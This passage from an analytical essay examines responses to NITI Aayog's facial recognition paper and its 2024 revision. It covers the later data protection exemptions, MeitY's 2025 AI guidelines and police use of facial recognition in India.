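Singh, Kansra and colleagues (2022), from a law and governance group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU), argued in *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* that no Indian law authorised facial recognition. They asked for a dedicated statute and a nationwide moratorium on all uses until it was in force. In 2020, CIS had suggested a moratorium only for uses that could cause great harm.

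The JNU group added a second condition for the police, that the moratorium should last until the technology was 100% accurate. But it also wrote that any regulations should reflect the "inherent inaccuracies" of facial recognition. If error is inherent, the condition can never be met and the moratorium becomes a permanent ban. Elsewhere, the group wrote that no error rate is acceptable and that the technology "requires to be banned". Asking for a ban from the start would have been clearer.

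Accuracy is also the wrong condition for lifting a moratorium on surveillance. A perfectly accurate system would remove the danger of mistaken arrest, but it would increase the threat to privacy and free assembly because it could identify everyone at a demonstration.

The group's legal argument was stronger. NITI Aayog had listed only three parts of the *Puttaswamy* test, leaving out the safeguards that Justice Kaul added. Singh and colleagues wanted the safeguards included as a fourth part, though they wrongly attributed them to the majority. Without that part, a law could authorise police cameras but set no rules for handling the images.

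They also thought consent was too weak a basis for regulation, because people rarely know what harm might follow from giving up their data. Anyone who collects data with consent should therefore have a duty to make sure no harm results. They asked who would pay for audits and what standards auditors would apply. They noted that Indian tenders for facial recognition specified no standard or test, and that India had no equivalent of NIST's testing programme.

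### Constitutional morality

The JNU group also objected that NITI Aayog had called constitutional morality a "cornerstone" in all its papers without defining it or showing how it led to the seven principles. The group was largely right about the definition, because an official who knows only that constitutional morality overrides social morality still does not know what it requires. Its complaint about the seven principles is somewhat overstated, since Part 1 referred to particular articles of the Constitution, though it did not derive each principle from them.

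In the facial recognition paper, NITI Aayog made constitutional morality a condition for using the technology, so the lack of a definition became a practical problem. A police chief who wants to put cameras at a protest could claim that public order is itself a constitutional value. The JNU group proposed adding the principles that the executive may not interfere with liberty without a valid law and that an injured person has a right to a remedy. Under the first principle, the police chief could not put up the cameras without such a law.

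### DSCI and SFLC.in

The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body that NASSCOM set up, broadly supported the paper. It favoured "soft legislation" in the form of guidelines on accuracy, transparency and suitable uses, along with legal authorisation and independent oversight. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which data protection authorities would supervise experiments. An airport could use a sandbox to test a new gate on volunteers, but a police trial on a public street would scan people who had not agreed to take part.

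DSCI had several of the same concerns as the rights groups. It wanted stricter controls on collections of face images that companies or agencies build without people's knowledge, and warned that treating everything posted online as public could legitimise mass surveillance. It also pointed out that NITI Aayog had not discussed the risks to children, although some states were using facial recognition to trace missing children. Those searches are especially difficult because children's faces change quickly, and NITI Aayog had listed ageing as a cause of error.

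DSCI and the JNU group both wanted a different way of classifying the technology. DSCI thought that legal duties should depend partly on whether a system performs 1:1 verification or 1:n identification. The JNU group proposed three categories based on the kind of injury and liability: commercial use, public services and law enforcement. The three schemes would treat some common uses differently:

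| Use | NITI Aayog | JNU group | DSCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding with Digi Yatra | Non-security | Commercial | 1:1 |
| Checking identity before giving out subsidised food | Non-security | Public service | 1:1 |
| A shop recognising returning customers | Unclear | Commercial | 1:n |
| Searching a crowd for suspects | Security | Law enforcement | 1:n |

The JNU group's scheme shows more clearly who could be hurt. A failed match may delay a passenger by a few minutes or leave a poor family without food, yet NITI Aayog put both uses in the same category. DSCI's distinction is more useful for a shop, which searches many faces but isn't a security agency. A regulator could use both approaches, and would probably need to for Digi Yatra, where a commercial service can pass data to the police.

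SFLC.in, which had criticised both earlier drafts, began its comments by "wholeheartedly" welcoming NITI Aayog's efforts. It hoped for more research on how the principles would apply to other types of AI.

### The charge of permissiveness

The draft's general statements do not support the implication in IFF's criticism that NITI Aayog was too permissive about police facial recognition. NITI Aayog opposed mandatory use, wanted privacy law to bind the police, and warned of gross violations of life and liberty. Taken literally, its rule that facial recognition must be voluntary would ban almost all police scanning of crowds, because people in a crowd have not agreed to it.

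The recommendations are much more permissive. NITI Aayog proposed no ban or moratorium for the police, and by making an exception for urgent surveillance, it assumed that such scanning would continue. It listed ten policing and monitoring systems but tested none of them against the seven principles. Digi Yatra was an easier case because its passengers could opt out and its operator had published at least one version of its policy. Reviewing the Surat police system would have forced NITI Aayog to decide whether its rule on consent applied to the police.

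NITI Aayog also did not apply its own legal standard. It wrote that both current and future systems must pass the *Puttaswamy* test, which requires a valid law. If the JNU group was right that no such law existed, the police systems in the annexe already failed the test, and the group's proposed moratorium until Parliament passed a statute followed from NITI Aayog's own position.

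## The revised facial recognition paper and later judgments, 2024–2026

In April 2024, about 17 months after the consultation closed, NITI Aayog reissued the facial recognition paper as a research paper. Most of the text matches the 2022 draft. The paper still contains the rule that facial recognition must never become mandatory, the division into security and non-security uses, and the list of 17 Indian systems. It still proposes no ban or moratorium on police use and reviews no police system. One of the few changes deletes the draft's clearest statement that privacy law should bind the police.

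### The disclaimer

In the draft, NITI Aayog called Vidhi its knowledge partner and credited two of its own staff with contributing to the writing. The 2024 version describes a study that NITI Aayog funded and Vidhi carried out. In a new disclaimer, NITI Aayog declines to confirm that the data or the method is accurate, and says responsibility for the findings and opinions "completely rests with" Vidhi.

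The 2020 working documents also had disclaimers, but they were drafts. NITI Aayog added one to the revised paper after the public had commented, when an institution would normally commit itself more firmly. The disclaimer makes the recommendations harder to use. If an airport enrols a whole family in Digi Yatra on the father's consent, his wife can point to the recommendation that every adult should consent separately, but the airport can reply that this is the opinion of a private think tank.

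The introduction still presents the document as the third paper in NITI Aayog's series, and the trade press read it that way. In July 2024, Biometric Update attributed the recommendations to NITI Aayog in the headline *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*.

Some of the changes predate April 2024. NITI Aayog had prepared an intermediate version, a "white paper" dated June 2023, that already contained the disclaimer. That was seven months after the consultation closed and two months before Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023.

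Parts of the 2024 paper were out of date when it appeared. It refers to a "prospective" data protection law that should require explicit consent, although the 2023 Act already required consent through a clear affirmative action. It lists Digi Yatra at only three airports, when the programme was running at more than a dozen. One passage describes Digi Yatra as "proposed", a few lines before naming the airports that use it.

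### Passages on surveillance

In the draft, NITI Aayog explained that facial recognition differs from other biometric methods because cameras can capture faces at a distance, "including through covert means". That phrase is missing from the 2024 paper and the white paper before it. But in its recommendations, NITI Aayog still called the "surreptitious nature" of facial recognition systems a significant concern and noted that people scanned by live cameras are usually unaware of it.

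The other deletion removed facts that appear nowhere else in the paper. In 2022, NITI Aayog had written that India was home to some of the most surveilled cities in the world, naming Delhi, Chennai, Hyderabad, Indore and Bangalore, and that the Indian market for surveillance equipment was growing by 20–25% a year. The 2024 paper still includes the next sentence, which compares India with other countries, so readers learn that China and Russia lead in the use of surveillance cameras, followed by cities in Britain, South Korea and the United States, but not how Indian cities rank.

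The cut also left a footnote pointing to the wrong source. The citation for the comparison with China and Russia begins with "Ibid", which used to refer to a survey of surveillance cameras. It now refers to an article about how Facebook trained its software on Instagram photographs.

A third apparent deletion is less serious. The draft's contents page listed an annex section on the threat to "non-participants", people who never joined a facial recognition programme but whose photographs end up in its database. The contents pages of the 2023 and 2024 versions omit this section, but a table in the body of the 2024 paper still sets out the whole argument.

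### Police use and state exemptions

The largest change concerns data protection. In a long paragraph of the draft, NITI Aayog called for a law that would keep the regulator, penalties and remedies of the withdrawn 2019 bill, set rigorous standards for storing biometric data, and protect privacy against state agencies "(including law enforcement)". The 2024 paper replaces that paragraph with one sentence, which describes another ministry's work and recommends nothing: "MeitY is involved in establishing the Data Protection Framework."

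When Jain criticised the draft in 2022, she acknowledged that NITI Aayog opposed broad exemptions for the state. The 2024 paper expresses no such opposition, and by then the exemptions were law. The 2023 Act kept the bill's provision allowing the central government to exempt agencies it names. A separate provision covers the investigation and prevention of crime, and the police can rely on it without being named. It exempts them from most duties under the Act, including notice and consent, though they must still keep the data secure. It also removes people's right to see or correct the data held on them.

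These exemptions do not displace the Constitution. The government must still satisfy the *Puttaswamy* test, and the 2024 paper still applies that test to every present and future government system. But it gives less guidance on how to do so. In the draft's recommendations, NITI Aayog had told governments to check proportionality in four steps, which the Supreme Court set out in 2018:

1. The measure has a legitimate goal.
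2. It is a suitable way to reach that goal.
3. No less restrictive alternative would be equally effective.
4. It does not have a disproportionate effect on the people whose rights it limits.

The third step could prevent a good deal of surveillance. Before a city scans everyone at a railway station to find a missing child, for example, it would have to consider whether giving the child's photograph to station staff would work as well. The 2024 recommendations omit the four steps and refer only to the three-part *Puttaswamy* test, so an official who reads only the recommendations will not find them. The steps remain in an earlier table, and they bind governments in any case because they come from the Supreme Court.

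The revised paper still contains the drafting slip that sets the *Puttaswamy* test against responsible AI and the disclosure exception for urgent surveillance. Its rule that facial recognition must be voluntary still conflicts with the police systems in the annex.

### Consent and redress

NITI Aayog left its advice on consent in Digi Yatra almost unchanged between the two versions, but weakened a few obligations elsewhere in the review. In the draft, it wrote that an agency "must" take responsibility for publishing standards on bias and errors, and in 2024 it changed this to "may". It also changed "must" to "should" in the passage on a mechanism for collecting passengers' feedback.

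One addition in the 2024 version creates a new difficulty with consent. Both versions require a human reviewer to take over doubtful cases, but in 2024 NITI Aayog added that the reviewer's feedback could help to train the system. The same paper requires explicit consent before anyone uses face data for a new purpose, and a passenger whom the gate fails to recognise has agreed to a check before boarding but not necessarily to the use of their data for training.

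Other additions strengthen the paper. The general recommendations, except those on procurement, now cover private as well as public systems, so a shop that uses cameras to recognise returning customers would come under the advice on audits and complaints. Independent audits must also support the explanations a system gives for its matches. This partly answers IFF's objection that such explanations do not help an innocent suspect, because an audit can measure how often the system is wrong, which a map of facial features does not show.

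The most useful additions are about redress. NITI Aayog now called it "crucial" to establish who is liable for harm from facial recognition, and to what extent. It also wrote that victims may need compensation if they lose money or suffer a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. For example, if police hold a man overnight because of a false match, he may lose a day's wages and may have a claim for false imprisonment. The earlier draft offered victims an ombudsman and, in serious cases, a constitutional court, but did not mention compensation.

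The 2024 paper does not settle whether the police force, the software company or both should pay him. The 2023 Act gives victims no right to compensation. Its fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees for a single type of breach, but they go to the government. The man would have to sue for damages or ask a High Court to order compensation for unlawful detention.

### Requests from the 2022 consultation

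Few of the respondents' main requests appear in the 2024 text.

| Request | Respondent | Result in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on police use | Jain, for IFF | Not met |
| Moratorium until Parliament passes a dedicated statute | Singh and colleagues | Not met |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Jain, for IFF | Not met; the main text does not discuss the subject |
| Safeguards as a fourth part of the *Puttaswamy* test | Singh and colleagues | Not met |
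| A definition of constitutional morality | Singh and colleagues | Not met; the only gloss is still "compliance with constitutional ethos" |
| A remedy for people who suffer harm | Singh and colleagues | Partly met, through the passages on liability and compensation |
| Legal duties that depend on 1:1 or 1:n use | DSCI | Not met |
| Attention to the risks for children | DSCI | Not met in the main text |

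The 2024 paper addresses IFF's doubts about airport queues a little better. In 2022, NITI Aayog had written that facial recognition could eliminate several inefficiencies at airports. The 2024 paper says more cautiously that it could "streamline operations", and adds that nobody has yet assessed in detail whether service has improved. But it still praises Digi Yatra's openness on the basis of version 7.5 of Digi Yatra's policy, which IFF had been unable to find.

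None of this shows that a particular submission caused a particular change. NITI Aayog did not publish a response to the comments alongside the paper, and an author might have made several of the additions, such as the one on liability, after rereading a draft.

### Critics who now cite the papers

Scholars seem to have paid little close attention to the revised paper. Most later judgments come from advocacy groups and industry bodies, which tend to mention NITI Aayog's work in passing when responding to newer policies.

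In early 2025, MeitY consulted the public on draft guidelines for AI governance. IFF criticised the draft for not putting constitutional morality into practice, thereby treating the central idea of the NITI Aayog papers as a standard that a later policy ought to meet. IT for Change, a Bengaluru organisation that works on technology and social justice, cited NITI Aayog's work in its own submission, though the citation alone does not amount to an endorsement.

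This is a notable change from 2022, when IFF thought the facial recognition paper had failed to address the technology's most harmful use. The two positions are compatible, because a group can find a policy too weak and still object when the next one drops its best feature. The constitutional basis had attracted praise from the start, and critics can hold the government to it without weakening their own case.

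NITI Aayog had not put constitutional morality into practice either, so MeitY could have adopted the phrase without changing how the police use cameras. IFF's criticism would be stronger if it included the conditions the JNU group proposed, a valid law and a remedy, because an official can tell whether a system meets them.

### MeitY's guidelines

MeitY published the final guidelines in November 2025. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. This is close to the advisory approach industry favoured in 2020 and 2021, and NASSCOM welcomed the guidelines.

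The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research organisation based in Washington, said the guidelines implicitly supersede the NITI Aayog papers. In practice this is probably right, since a company that wants to know the government's position on AI will look to MeitY, the ministry responsible for technology. MeitY also had little to repeal, because NITI Aayog's principles were advice, and anyone can still follow them.

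MeitY's decision matters more to the dispute over binding rules than anything NITI Aayog wrote. Unlike NITI Aayog, MeitY can draft a bill for the government to introduce in Parliament, and it already makes rules under the Information Technology Act. Critics who asked for binding principles in 2020 were asking a think tank that could not deliver them, but by 2025 they were asking MeitY, which could have started the process and chose not to.

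Existing laws can deal with some harms from AI. If a lender's software rejects applicants because of their caste, the banking regulator can intervene. The argument is much weaker for police facial recognition, because the main privacy law exempts most of what the police do with it. The duties that the law does impose were also slow to arrive, since the government issued detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with most of them.

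### Police use since the revision

The courts could still impose limits that the policy papers did not. In 2021, police in Hyderabad stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, asked him to take off his mask, and photographed him. With IFF's support, he petitioned the Telangana High Court, arguing that police facial recognition in the state had no basis in law and disproportionately intruded on privacy. In January 2022, the court asked the state to respond, but it appears not to have ruled on the merits.

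Masood's case concerns a kind of use that NITI Aayog did not examine. The only Telangana police system in its annex is Darpan, a tool for finding missing children. A ruling that the police need a specific law would bind the state, regardless of the status of the paper and its disclaimer. A ruling for the police would weaken the JNU group's claim that no Indian law authorises the technology.

Police reportedly used facial recognition at the international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Under the 2024 paper, they should have scanned only people who consented, and should have disclosed the system unless an urgent threat prevented them. Neither recommendation binds the police.
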